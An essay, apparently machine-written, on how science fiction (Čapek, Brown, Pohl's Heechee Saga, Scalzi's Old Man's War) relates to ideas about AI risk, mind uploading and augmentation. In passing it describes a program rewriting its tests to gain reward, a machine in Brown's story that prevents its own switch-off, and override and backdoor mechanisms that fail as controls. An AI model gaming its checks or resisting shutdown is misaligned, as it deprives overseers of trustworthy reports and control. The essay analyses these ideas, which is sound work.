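# Science fiction as a source of ideas about AI risk, mind uploading and human enhancement

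## What it means for a story to shape thinking about AI

Many people first encountered the idea of a machine cleverer than themselves in science fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), written more than twenty years before the first electronic computer was built, manufactured workers revolt and leave one human alive. Novelists and film-makers have since depicted minds stored in machines, rebuilt human bodies and computers that turn on their operators. Scientists, philosophers and company leaders now discuss some of these as practical possibilities, and people disagree about how much the stories influenced that discussion.

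When someone remarks that advanced AI might be dangerous, a listener may answer, "Like the Terminator?" In James Cameron's 1984 film, a military computer network becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and sends humanlike robots after the survivors. The listener may be joking, dismissing the worry or sincerely asking what the speaker has in mind, but in each case the speaker has to accept the film's picture of the danger or correct it. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers, addresses this reaction right after defining its subject, under the heading "Sounds a lot like science fiction." Its reply is mostly a list of people who take the matter seriously, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Such a list may persuade readers that the topic is respectable, but it doesn't give them a different picture of the danger.

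### The basic concepts

Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer and running it there. Researchers have worked out one version, whole brain emulation, in the most detail. A technician would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each one with an electron microscope. Software would then use the images to map the neurons and their connections, and a computer would simulate the resulting network. If this worked, the uploaded mind might run much faster than a biological brain, and someone could copy or edit it. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and nobody knows how detailed the simulation would need to be. One set of estimates from 2008 ranges from 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a coarse model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³, for a model that follows single molecules. Philosophers also dispute whether the copy would be the same person, which matters especially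 if the scan destroys the original.

Augmentation means raising human physical or mental abilities with implants, drugs, genetic changes or a new body. It differs from uploading mainly because the person stays a person, at least at first. Brain implants already exist, and the company Neuralink reported its first human implant in 2024. That work aims chiefly to help people with paralysis do things that most people can already do. Fiction tends to start instead with healthy recruits who want to be stronger or quicker than any human is naturally.

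In an intelligence explosion, machines that improve machines soon become far more capable than people. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, gave the standard argument in a paper that most writers date to 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

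The definition implies only that the machine is better than people at designing machines, and leaves open how large each further improvement will be. Suppose the first improvement is worth ten points. If each later gain is half the one before, the total never passes twenty, but if each is a tenth larger than the one before, the total grows without limit. Much of the later debate about the intelligence explosion is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who quoted Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the word "singularity" for the point past which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable.

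An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not want. For example, developers who want working code might reward a program whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the program might learn to rewrite the tests. The Terminator misleads most on this point, because misalignment requires neither malice nor consciousness. Misalignment is also separate from the intelligence explosion, since a weak system can be misaligned and do little harm, and a very powerful one might do just what people want. The worry is about systems that are both powerful and misaligned. Good saw this, and called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

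### What a story can supply

The simplest thing a reader can take from a story is an idea, a possibility they had not considered. For example, Good's paper mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. The story raises an objection to his own argument, because the chain of machines designing better machines could break if one of them had reasons to stop.

A story can also supply a word, as Čapek's play did with "robot", which people who have never heard of the play use daily. Words spread more widely than plots but preserve less of the original story. Čapek's robots, for example, were organic creatures, which the word no longer implies.

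Framing works differently, because it can steer what people ask about a subject without adding to what they believe. A framing is the picture or question someone chooses to introduce the subject. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* opens with "Answer", a short story that Fredric Brown published in 1954. An engineer connects all the computers of ninety-six billion planets, and a colleague asks the combined machine whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is one now. When the engineer leaps for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. Someone introduced to AI through this scene will naturally ask whether people could turn such a machine off, even if they believe none of the story. They will ask later, if at all, who owns the machine or what it does to wages.

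A story can also motivate people to enter the field. A teenager might read a novel about thinking machines and years later take a job building them or trying to make them safe. This may be the most consequential effect a story can have, but it leaves almost no trace in the work itself, because researchers rarely mention in technical papers that a novel drew them to the field.

The last item is the default picture, the course of events that people assume when nobody has specified one. Someone who hears about AI risk and asks "Like the Terminator?" is drawing on a default picture. Its unstated assumptions are that the danger arrives suddenly, the machine hates people and has a body, and a brave few can fight back. A person may still hold some of these assumptions after rejecting the film as nonsense.

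### Influence, resemblance and common cause

In the strict sense, a story influenced someone if it changed what they thought or did, so that without it they would have believed something else, chosen another word or taken another job. People easily mistake resemblance for influence, partly because a story and a later idea can look strikingly alike.

The resemblance between Brown's fused switch and an earlier remark by Turing is compatible with influence but comes nowhere near establishing it. In 1951 Turing warned that thinking machines might come to outstrip their makers, and that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they kept the machines subservient by, for instance, "turning off the power at strategic moments". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes this warning and places it beside Good's ultraintelligent machine and HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film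 *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Three years after Turing's warning, Brown wrote a story in which the switch fails. He may have known of the remark, but anyone who imagines a dangerous machine will soon think of unplugging it, and anyone who wants to write a story about it will make the unplugging fail.

A third possibility is that the novelist and the researcher have similar ideas because both drew on the same nonfiction. This is a serious rival explanation for anything written after 1965, because Good's argument was in print by then. If a novel from 1990 and a technical report from 2010 both describe machines that design their successors, the researcher may have taken the idea from Good without reading the novel. A case for influence needs either a shared detail that is missing from Good's paper, such as a coined word, or a record that the researcher read the novel. When the novelist and the researcher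 are the same person, as with Vinge, it may be unclear whether the fiction influenced the research or the reverse.

### I. J. Good and *2001*

Influence ran both ways between science fiction and research in Good's career. After describing the intelligence explosion in his 1965 paper, he finds it curious that people so seldom make the point outside science fiction, and adds, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He had clearly read some, and thought its writers had noticed something his colleagues had missed.

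This does not show that Good got the idea from fiction. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already written that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. Whether it ended in Utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In a 1990s interview, retold in James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good named two things that had provoked him to write the 1965 paper: a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb on how neurons learn, and the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that IBM had hired him to evaluate. Barrat adds that Good and Turing had talked about intelligent machines during the war. Fiction was one of several possible sources, and Good's own testimony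 favours the others.

There is better evidence that science influenced fiction. Stanley Kubrick called on Good while making *2001*, according to The Guardian's 2009 obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, and a photograph survives of Good at the studios in Borehamwood during the production. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the story with Kubrick, named Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in it to explain how HAL could think, as the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* records.

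Good's contribution to HAL is much less certain. The obituarist supposes that Good "must have seemed the obvious man" to consult, given what he had published. An archivist's article at Virginia Tech, where Good taught from 1967, goes further, saying that HAL "presumably owed much" to him. Both claims are inferences that go beyond the record. There is at least a first-hand account from Minsky, who recalls in *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001"* that he doubted the talking machines would understand very well what they were saying. If he remembered correctly, Kubrick heard the doubt and made HAL fluent and comprehending anyway.

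Good's change of mind about AI could easily be mistaken for the influence of a film. His 1965 paper began by declaring that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998, in an autobiographical note that Barrat later obtained from Good's assistant, he suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". By then he had helped with a film about HAL, a murderous computer, but the reason he gave for his fear was international competition, which he thought would prevent anyone from stopping the machines from taking over.

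### What each kind of evidence can show

Comparing two texts can show that passages are alike and which came first. If the supposed source came later, the comparison rules out influence. It can support influence only if the passages share a detail so peculiar that neither coincidence nor a common source explains it.

Testimony can reveal more, because only the person concerned can report a motive. But people reconstruct their own histories and prefer to credit some influences over others, and interviewers seldom seek out engineers whom no novel influenced. People may also be unaware of a framing or default picture they hold, and then asking them will not reveal it.

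A citation, a letter, a film credit or a character's name on a product can show that a person had encountered a story by a particular date, without relying on anyone's memory. It doesn't show that the story influenced their thinking, because an author may reach a conclusion by reasoning and mention the novel afterwards to make the writing livelier.

Surveys can measure how many people hold a given picture of AI and whether it is more common among those who watch more science fiction. Surveys alone cannot show which came first, since people who already fear or admire machines may seek out films about them. Experiments address this by randomly assigning people to read different stories. The groups are then alike on average beforehand, so researchers can attribute a later difference in their answers to the story, allowing for chance. But these experiments usually measure something narrow, such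 as answers to a questionnaire ten minutes after reading, rather than a larger effect such as a choice of career. Researchers can run a better-controlled version on language models, the AI systems that learn from huge collections of text, by training copies of one model on different stories and comparing how they behave.

Comparing what stories predicted with what happened can show whether fiction is a good guide to the future. It shows little about whether fiction influenced people, since a very inaccurate film may have influenced millions. Such forecasting records matter to the dispute over what the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called fictional evidence, meaning events in a story that someone treats as observed cases from which to generalise.

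### Three series

In Frederik Pohl's Heechee Saga, which begins with *Gateway* (1977), the psychotherapist is a computer program. In later volumes, some people live on after death as "machine-stored" minds, Pohl's term for uploading. In John Scalzi's *Old Man's War* (2005) and its sequels, an army recruits elderly people and moves them into young, engineered bodies with computers in their heads. Ken MacLeod's Fall Revolution novels, published from 1995 to 1999, are about uploaded people who have far surpassed ordinary humans, and the humans who want to keep them in check.

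The three series cover uploading, augmentation and something close to an intelligence explosion, and they differ on which of these to fear. They have loyal readers but are much less famous than the Terminator, so a trace of these novels in someone's thinking would be more informative than another mention of a film that everybody knows. Because the series were picked for their subject matter, they cannot show how often fiction influences people. All three also appeared after Good's paper, so a novel may resemble a later technical idea only because both drew on his work.

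## Pohl's Heechee novels: machine therapists and stored minds

Frederik Pohl (1919–2013) worked in science fiction as an author, editor and literary agent for more than seventy years, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Pohl, Frederik*. His Heechee Saga began with a novella in 1972 and grew to five novels. *Gateway* (1977), the first and best known, won the Hugo and Nebula awards. In the next three, published between 1980 and 1987, its narrator, Robinette Broadhead, becomes very rich and later lives on inside a computer after his death.

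The Heechee are aliens who visited the solar system hundreds of thousands of years ago and disappeared, leaving machines that people can operate but can't explain. Pohl's humans therefore acquire starships, and eventually stored minds, without first developing the science behind them.

### Ships that nobody understands

Gateway is a hollow asteroid where the Heechee left nearly a thousand small ships. Prospectors can choose a setting and launch, but they don't know where the setting leads, how long the trip will take or whether the ship has enough fuel to return. They pack as much food as will fit, and on some trips it runs out. Engineers who tried to find out how the ships work met with disaster, as did crews who changed the setting in flight. The Gateway Corporation, which runs the asteroid for a group of governments, therefore relies on trial and error. It sends out volunteers from a poor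 and overcrowded Earth and pays those who return with something valuable.

Pohl shows the results through "sidebars", short documents set among the chapters, including mission reports and classified advertisements. He used them because he wanted to say everything he knew about an invented world, as he explained in a postscript to the novel, printed in the science fiction magazine Galaxy (1977). According to the critic's tribute *Frederik Pohl* (2013), the sidebars even include computer source code. Many of the mission reports end in deaths. Gizmodo's reviewer finds the book frightening because Pohl underplays this and his characters treat a horrible death as an ordinary hazard of the work.

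The Corporation learns less from crews that vanish than from crews that return and describe what they found. When a crew vanishes, it cannot tell whether the ship flew into a star or the passengers starved halfway home. Its records are therefore fullest for the safest settings. The risk also mounts for anyone who keeps flying: if one trip in ten were fatal (an invented figure), a prospector would have about a 73% chance of surviving three, the number Broadhead makes. On his second trip, he experiments without permission, disables his ship and accidentally finds a route that saves about a hundred days. The Corporation fines him for the ship and pays him a larger bonus for the route.

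Using a powerful technology before anyone understands it may be reasonable if volunteers take the risk and somebody keeps records, but only when accidents harm nobody else, as when a lost ship kills only its crew. In the second novel, *Beyond the Blue Event Horizon* (1980), Pohl describes a Heechee device that harms people who never volunteered. Wan, a boy who has grown up alone on an alien station, amuses himself in a "dreaming chamber" without knowing that it projects his dreams at the whole population of Earth. His dreams have given people there a mysterious fever about twice a year for a decade. Explorers find the chamber and dismantle it, but one of them, old, stranded and half mad, later reconnects it and uses it to threaten the planet.

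The saga depicts unexplained technology in two different ways, and the more famous depiction is the more reassuring. Anyone who compares AI development to launching a Heechee ship needs to explain why a failure would be like losing the ship rather than like the fever, which struck people who had never agreed to the experiment.

### A therapist with an override

Broadhead's third trip takes two ships too close to a black hole. The crews plan to put everyone in one ship and push the other towards the hole, but Broadhead ends up alone in the ship they meant to sacrifice, and that ship escapes instead. He leaves the others behind, including Klara, the woman he loves. He comes home rich but miserable, can't remember why he is miserable, and goes into therapy with a computer program.

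Broadhead calls his machine therapist Sigfrid von Shrink. Reactor's *Absentee aliens* (2011) quotes the novel's opening, where he says this isn't the analyst's real name, "since being a machine he hasn't got a name". Broadhead never settles whether Sigfrid is a "he" or an "it". Sigfrid runs on a large shared computer and reads his patient through sensors during the sessions. He asks Freudian questions, notices when Broadhead dodges them and asks again.

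The idea of a computer therapist predates Pohl's novels. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist largely by turning a user's statements into questions. The same year the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested in a medical journal that one time-shared computer might treat several hundred patients an hour. Pohl may also have drawn on his own life. *An Old Friend*, a review in Alien Soup, notes that Pohl's memoir is frank about his mental health and reasonably infers that the fictional sessions "are clearly based on real experience of therapy".

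At first the program, Sigfrid, has much more power over the conversation than its patient, Broadhead. Then S. Ya. Lavorovna, a computer specialist Broadhead is seeing, gives him an override phrase. Once he says it, Sigfrid has to stop directing the session and obey him.

Unlike Fredric Brown's fused switch, Pohl's override works at once, and Sigfrid can neither refuse nor pretend to comply. It suggests that builders will keep a separate, simpler channel of command beneath a machine's mind, however subtle that mind becomes. Nobody has managed to guarantee such a channel for today's language models. But Broadhead is a patient, not Sigfrid's builder or owner, and he uses a borrowed password to escape questions he needs to answer. Sigfrid perfectly obeys whoever has the phrase, which makes him a worse therapist and shows that a control mechanism can fail even when the machine doesn't resist.

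The treatment eventually succeeds. Broadhead remembers what happened, and Sigfrid points out that time passes so slowly near a black hole that his crewmates are still alive. Broadhead concludes that Klara will therefore still be alive when he dies, and will still believe that he betrayed her.

In the closing lines, Sigfrid tells Broadhead that he envies him his life, or does so hypothetically. The postscript in Galaxy includes a short last chapter that Pohl had cut, in which Broadhead wonders whether Sigfrid's talk was real or a "crazy electronic fantasy". Broadhead plans to ask S. Ya. about "laying machine emotions onto machine intelligence", and hopes he can begin to heal Sigfrid in return. Pohl also says that, as Sigfrid came to seem more important, he thought for a while that the book might be Sigfrid's story.

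The cut chapter spells out an assumption that readers of the published novel can easily take for granted, that intelligence comes first and feeling is a further layer that somebody might or might not add. On that view, a program could understand a person's grief perfectly and feel nothing. This claim about minds is contested, and the novel offers a very likeable example of it but no argument for it.

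### An adviser with Einstein's face

By the second novel Broadhead has married S. Ya., now called Essie, and she has written him a scientific adviser, a program with Albert Einstein's appearance and manner. Albert isn't an uploaded mind, because nothing in the program was copied from Einstein's brain. He knows far more physics than Broadhead and explains it patiently, usually more than once because Broadhead doesn't follow the first time.

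Pohl lets readers check one of Albert's theories against the truth. Albert conjectures that the Heechee tampered with the universe so that it will collapse and begin again on different physical principles, and then hid inside a black hole. The last chapter, told from a Heechee captain's point of view, shows that Albert is right about the tampering and the hiding place but has blamed the wrong species, and that the Heechee are hiding from whoever did it. Broadhead cannot tell which part of the theory is wrong, because Albert delivers all of it in the same confident, kindly voice, and as a result he is terrified of the Heechee.

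In *The Annals of the Heechee* (1987), humans and the Heechee believe that the Assassins, the beings of pure energy the Heechee fled, threaten organic life everywhere. The Assassins turn out not to be enemies, but they reveal this in conversation with one of Broadhead's data-gathering programs, so the characters have to rely on a machine's report about the greatest danger they know of.

Albert makes it feel natural that a machine could know far more than its owner and still work for him contentedly. Good used the phrase "docile enough" to mark this as a condition that someone would have to meet. Albert meets it before the story begins, because his program was written by Essie, who is brilliant and fond of her husband. The books give little reason to think about an adviser whose programmer was careless or worked for somebody else.

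### From the Dead Men to Broadhead

Wan's only friends on the alien station are the "Dead Men", recordings of the personalities of dead Gateway prospectors. They are self-aware and can talk by radio, but they are barely sane, and the explorers who question them learn very little of use. Some of the crews missing from the Corporation's records have therefore survived, in a sense, as damaged data in a Heechee machine.

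One of them, Henrietta, knows a good deal about how Heechee technology works. Essie builds a simulation of Henrietta's husband to draw out this knowledge, and Henrietta confides in it. Broadhead and the others use what she reveals to steer the station back to Earth, something people had not learned to do from years of blind launches.

The trick also bears on identity. The characters treat Henrietta as a person, or the remains of one, because a machine recorded her when she died, and they treat the husband as a fake because Essie wrote him. Yet Henrietta, who had been married to the man, can't tell that this isn't him. If an imitation can deceive a spouse, a stored person's familiar conversation can't by itself show that the original has survived.

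The station also has a much older stored mind in charge. More than half a million years ago the Heechee took some of humanity's early ancestors from Earth and left their descendants in the care of a machine intelligence made from one of them. The descendants fear this "Oldest One" as a god. When armed strangers arrive, it doesn't know what to do, so it sends the station towards the centre of the galaxy to ask its makers for advice. Everybody aboard is in danger because a confused mind controls the engines, though it is neither especially clever nor malicious.

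Broadhead's own storage goes much better. By the time he dies, in *Heechee Rendezvous* (1984), a machine can record the pattern of a dying person's mind, and a computer program can run the record. The person then wakes in simulated surroundings and can speak to the living. Pohl doesn't say how finely the machine must copy the brain, which is most of the difficulty in research on whole brain emulation. The progress from the Dead Men to Broadhead suggests that storage is a technology like any other, whose early versions work badly and later ones reliably, and that madness is a fault engineers will fix.

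EBSCO's summary of the series describes Broadhead as "ultimately stored as a form of machine intelligence". The phrase also fits Albert, and the later books treat the two much alike. They run on the same sort of hardware and keep each other company, although Broadhead began as a man and Albert as Essie's software.

Stored people think far faster than living ones. In *Annals*, Broadhead finds talking to the living so slow that he can leave a "doppel", a simplified copy of himself, to continue the conversation while he does something else. If a stored mind ran, say, a thousand times faster than a brain, a ten-second remark would seem to it to last nearly three hours. Pohl had already used the reverse case in *Gateway*, where only moments pass for Klara beside the black hole while Broadhead ages.

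Pohl doesn't suggest that thinking faster would make a mind more powerful. Broadhead has centuries of thinking time by the standards of the living, but he remains an anxious, guilty and rather self-absorbed man who misses people. He doesn't redesign his mind or try to design a better one. In the novels a fast mind is mainly a lonely one, and having a great many of them leads to nothing like Good's intelligence explosion.

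Pohl suggests that the copy is still Broadhead mostly by having him say "I" both before and after his death. The narrator's memories and jokes are the same, so readers have to make a deliberate effort to see him as somebody new. Philosophers who think that a person survives wherever their memories and character continue would agree that he is Broadhead. Those who think that a person is a living body would say that Broadhead died and a very good replica continued the story. The narration is compatible with both views, since a replica would sincerely tell the story the same way. The doppel complicates the first view, because it also has some of Broadhead's memories and manner, but he doesn't regard it as himself.

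### "The Tunnel under the World"

Pohl had written about copied minds more than twenty years before *Gateway*, and much less hopefully. In "The Tunnel under the World" (1955), Guy Burckhardt wakes from a nightmare of an explosion on 15 June and goes to work in his small town, where the advertising has become strangely aggressive. The next morning is 15 June again. He learns that the explosion was real and killed everyone in the town. An advertising man named Dorchin has copied the dead people's minds into tiny robots and rebuilt the town on a table top. He tries a new campaign on them each day and wipes their memories each night.

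Pohl had worked as an advertising copywriter, which probably explains the story better than any theory about machines. As in the Heechee books, he assumes that a copied mind would feel from the inside like the person it came from, and Burckhardt does not know he is a copy until someone shows him. The stories differ in who owns the machine. Broadhead's wife stores him because she wants to keep him, while Burckhardt wakes up as a stranger's property, with no legal existence and no way to remember what is being done to him. Dorchin finds the copies in this earlier story so useful because they are excellent, whereas someone who knew only the later novels might think of uploading as a medical rescue whose main risk is a bad copy.

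### How far the books travelled

There is little evidence that the series influenced thinking about AI. *Sixty Billion Gigabits* (Paul, 1982) discusses liberation through machines in the first two novels, but the essay is literary criticism and appeared in a collection on machines in science fiction. No AI researcher, philosopher or transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to overcome human biological limits) is known to have said that Sigfrid, Albert or the Dead Men gave them an idea. Nor is there any documented collaboration like Minsky's work with Kubrick on *2001*.

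Pohl's one notable connection with research on uploading was "Souls in Silicon", an article he wrote with the roboticist Hans Moravec for the magazine *Omni* in 1993. By then all four novels about Broadhead were in print, but Moravec had already published his own proposal for moving a mind into a machine, in *Mind Children* (1988). The article shows that the two men shared an interest in the subject, but not whether the novels contributed to Moravec's.

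## Scalzi's Old Man's War: new bodies and computers in the head

Unlike Pohl, whose dead live on as programs, the American novelist John Scalzi gives his characters a second life in new biological bodies. *Old Man's War* (2005) is the first of seven novels in a series, and Scalzi has said he modelled it on *Starship Troopers*, Robert Heinlein's 1959 novel about soldiers in powered armour.

The series won the Hugo Award for Best Series on 30 August 2026 (The Hugo Awards, *2026 Hugo Awards Results*, 2026). In that category, 408 of the 1,579 voters put it first (LAcon V, *2026 Hugo, Lodestar and Astounding Awards*, 2026). Buhlert, in *Some Comments on the 2026 Hugo Winners* (2026), called the win "something of a capstone honour". Because fans vote for the award, it is good evidence that science fiction readers still love the books, but it is no evidence that engineers or ethicists use them.

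### The bargain

John Perry, a retired advertising writer, joins the Colonial Defense Forces at 75. This army fights aliens for habitable planets, and few of its recruits survive. Perry and his wife Kathy signed letters of intent and gave DNA samples at 65, but Kathy has since died. Recruits can never return to Earth, and the army doesn't tell them how it will make them fit to fight. They all assume it can make them young again, since nobody would send 75-year-olds into battle. Perry guesses at gene therapy or cloned replacement parts.

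Perry agreed to have his youth restored, but the army also enhances him. Evans, Gross and Shandler (2025) write in *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare* that enhancement is commonly defined as raising a physical or cognitive capacity above what is typical for the species. By that definition, making Perry 20 again wouldn't count, because a 20-year-old's capacities are typical for humans. His green skin, cat's eyes, artificial "SmartBlood" and brain computer, the BrainPal, go well beyond that. Perry is already in the new body when he asks about it, and the doctor offers him a brochure.

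### The transfer

In Scalzi's *Old Man's War*, the ship's doctor, Dr Russell, puts sensors in Perry's head and spends two days recording his brain while Perry does peculiar tasks, such as telling a naked woman about his seventh birthday party. Russell uses the recordings only as a template for preparing the new brain. He explains that "consciousness can't be recorded", so Perry's has to be live when it moves to the new brain.

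Russell connects Perry's brain to a bank of computers, then connects the computers to the new brain. Perry feels an echo, and across the room the new body opens its eyes. After a rush of memories, he sees Russell's face and the back of Russell's head at the same time. He is aware in both bodies and speaks from both mouths. Russell taps his screen again, and Perry is in the new body only, watching the old one close its eyes.

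Scalzi settles the question of whether Perry survives the transfer by leaving no gap in his narration. A reader who thinks Perry died has to say when, and Perry describes no moment when his awareness stopped. If Russell had put him to sleep, destroyed the old brain and woken the new body an hour later, Perry would have the same memories, but readers could much more easily suspect that a replica had replaced him.

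The double awareness doesn't rule that out. Perhaps one mind spread across two brains and then withdrew from the first. Or perhaps there were briefly two minds, which the link synchronized so closely that each thought it was the only Perry. In that case, cutting the link left one in the new body to tell the story and the other in the old body with a few seconds to live. The narration fits both readings, as Broadhead's did.

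After the link is cut, the old Perry stares at the new one as if aware that something strange has happened, which fits the two-mind reading uncomfortably well. The new Perry then touches his old face, finds it warm and recoils. Russell quickly assures him that the body is brain dead, because he shut the brain down once the transfer was complete. But it is unclear who was staring if everything that made Perry a person had already left the old body.

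The recruit ahead of Perry fainted, so Russell transferred him while he was unconscious and expects him to wake up as himself. If Russell is right, a recruit can survive without being aware in two places, and the double awareness only reassures Perry and the reader. Afterwards Russell asks Perry for his name and birthday, but this doesn't show that Perry survived either, since a copy would know both.

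The dispute over Broadhead's survival applies to Perry too. *From Here to There* (Marks 2009) takes the bodily view and argues that a teleporter kills anyone whose body it destroys, which would mean that Perry died in Russell's examination room. *Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker 2011) argues that uploading raises no harder problems of identity than moving to another body does. If so, readers who accept that Perry survived can deny that Broadhead survives in a computer in Pohl's novels only if they have a separate reason to think that computers can't support a mind.

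### When the original is still alive

If a machine instead scanned Perry overnight without harming him and woke a copy the next morning, the copy would remember going to bed in the old body and would sincerely say that the procedure had worked. But the original Perry would still be in his 75-year-old body. He would probably object if Russell then came to shut down his brain, even if he knew the copy was healthy.

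The philosopher Derek Parfit used a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller steps into a scanner that sends a replica to Mars but leaves him on Earth, where he learns that the machine has damaged his heart and he will die within days. Perry's old body would also die within days, though Russell has left it unable to protest. Scalzi may have known Parfit's example, but there is no record that he drew on it.

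Scalzi wrote a version of this case himself in *The Ghost Brigades* (2006). Charles Boutin, one of the army's leading experts on consciousness transfer, defects to an alliance of alien species and leaves behind a copy of his mind in a computer, which Russell had said was impossible. To find out what Boutin is planning, the army grows a soldier, Jared Dirac, from Boutin's DNA and tries to put the copy into his brain. This seems to fail, and Dirac begins life as an ordinary private. Dirac later develops Boutin's memories and traits, but he keeps his own moral views and opposes him.

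Hardly any reader will think that Dirac is Boutin, because Boutin is alive elsewhere. But if Boutin had died and the copy of his mind had fully taken hold in Dirac, many readers would probably say that Boutin had survived, as they do with Perry. Some philosophers accept that a person's survival can depend on whether someone else also has a claim to be that person. Others find it absurd that it could depend on what has happened to a different body on another planet.

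Boutin eventually transfers himself into Dirac's body, which ends Dirac's consciousness because the body already had somebody in it. The same kind of procedure saves Perry, whose new body was apparently empty, although the army's claim is the only evidence for that.

### Who controls the BrainPal

Perry has to name his BrainPal, the computer in his head, and chooses an obscenity. The BrainPal translates alien languages, carries silent conversations between soldiers and plays old cartoons. He also can't fire his rifle without it. But Perry has lived 75 years, so he can compare the information it gives him with what he already knows.

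Soldiers in the Special Forces, known as the Ghost Brigades, can't do this. The army grows them as adults from the DNA of volunteers who died before they could enlist. Their BrainPals start up their minds and supply a synthetic consciousness until they develop identities of their own. When one of them meets something unfamiliar, her BrainPal immediately loads an explanation into her mind, so she seems to know everything. Jane Sagan, who rescues Perry after a battle, is six years old. The army grew her from Kathy's DNA, as Kathy's letter of intent allowed, and she has none of Kathy's memories.

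Whoever writes the explanations therefore has great power over what Sagan believes. The army could mislead her without threats or orders, and she would have little experience of her own to help her catch the lie. Scalzi makes the danger more concrete with Boutin, who uses a backdoor in the BrainPal to disable a raiding party, leaving many of the soldiers catatonic. Boutin also plans to attack humanity's government with a BrainPal virus, but Dirac has hidden a program in a message for him. The program kills Boutin by oxidising the SmartBlood in his stolen body.

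Boutin's backdoor has the same weakness as Broadhead's override phrase, but it gives access to the computers in people's heads. An army that wants a way to stop its own soldiers risks an enemy learning to use it.

### Intelligence without consciousness

The Obin, one of the species allied with Boutin, are intelligent but have no individual consciousness. The Consu, a far more advanced species, gave them intelligence without it. The Obin know they lack consciousness and badly want it, and Boutin wins their help by promising to supply it. Pohl had imagined emotion as a layer that could be added to a thinking machine, and Scalzi treats consciousness in much the same way in living creatures.

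The Obin's longing for consciousness is hard to explain, because if they have no experiences, lacking it can't feel bad to them. Perhaps they want consciousness only in the sense that they reliably act to get it, as a chess program reliably makes moves that help it win. That would explain their alliance with Boutin, but not why they would choose this goal over any other.

The Obin also make it seem that an intelligent being without consciousness could simply tell us that it isn't conscious. A language model's statements about its own experience are much weaker evidence than the Obin's, because it learned to talk about experience from human writing.

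### No machine cleverer than its owner

Nobody in the series builds a machine that surpasses people and then improves itself. The BrainPal is quick and knowledgeable, but it remains a tool. The Consu, an ancient species with religious motives, are far more capable than humans, but nothing suggests that people could create something similar by accident.

It is odd that the series leaves out uploading people into computers, since the army can already transfer consciousness. One reader, bahanonu, asks in *book review* why people with this ability still use human brains when they could upload themselves. Even in *The End of All Things* (2015), conspirators who want one mind to run a spaceship put a kidnapped pilot's brain in a box.

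Scalzi needs people at the controls, since a war between machines would leave Perry with nothing to do. His picture of augmentation is optimistic about the technology and suspicious of whoever supplies it. Moving into a new body takes minutes and almost always works. Russell has lost one patient in thousands of transfers. The harm comes from secrecy, war and hidden access to the implant. Someone whose default picture came from these novels would ask who owns the computer in a soldier's head, but might never consider that a computer could have aims of its own.

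*Old Man's War* (2025), an article from the headset brand VIVE, applies the novel to real technology, suggesting that upgraded humans could be more useful in war than robots. It cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on how little power a brain needs. Hinton calls the brain's way of working "mortal computation" because its knowledge dies with it, whereas a digital system's knowledge can move to new hardware. The article avoids this problem by assuming Scalzi's transfer of minds into new bodies, which nobody knows how to perform.

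### Soldiers and ethicists who mention the novel

At a military simulation conference in 2023, an audience member raised the idea in *Old Man's War* and asked a panel on "super soldiers" whether the technology they were discussing could keep experienced veterans in service longer or bring in older recruits. VICE's *Pentagon Scientists Discuss Cybernetic ‘Super Soldiers’ That Feel Nothing While Killing* reports that the panellists liked the idea, and that one of them, the research scientist J.J. Walcutt, said it might give retired veterans a sense of purpose. The novel prompted a question among people who work on such technology, but there is no sign that it started or changed a project.

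The panel's examples came from more famous stories. The moderator introduced the subject with Captain America and Iron Man, and the programme showed the armoured hero of the *Halo* video games. Walcutt talked about synthetic blood beside a slide about soldiers who could regrow limbs. Perry's body has both features, but the military has its own reasons to want them. Later, the moderator asked what would happen to modified soldiers when their service ended, and a panellist joked, "Termination." Scalzi gives his soldiers a kinder future. Russell, who has been through the transfer twice, tells Perry that he won't have to stay green forever.

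The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers* (2023) lists *Starship Troopers*, *Dune* and the Marvel heroes among the works that shaped public understanding of super soldiers, but does not list Scalzi. It also describes a report written for the US Army in 1988, 17 years before Scalzi's novel appeared, which considered enhanced "warrior monks" and concluded that military enhancement had little future.

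Kamienski, a professor of security studies, makes the clearest use of the BrainPal in writing on brain implants. He opens *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* with the device and asks whether something like it is really far-fetched. He then describes a system that would read a soldier's brain signals, use AI to detect overload or anxiety, and stimulate the brain to correct it. Soldiers would not be aware of the system working, so they might feel in control while it narrowed their options.

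Perry's BrainPal doesn't fit this worry well, because Perry knows when it is talking to him. The version that starts up Sagan's mind would fit better, but Kamienski doesn't discuss it. He uses the novel only as an opening example and bases his argument on reports from patients with deep-brain stimulation, some of whom felt "like a machine", and on a study in which people followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80 percent of the time.

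No developer of brain implants is known to have credited the BrainPal, and Iain M. Banks gave his characters a "neural lace" before Scalzi's novel appeared. No philosopher is known to have changed their view of personal identity because of the transfer scene.

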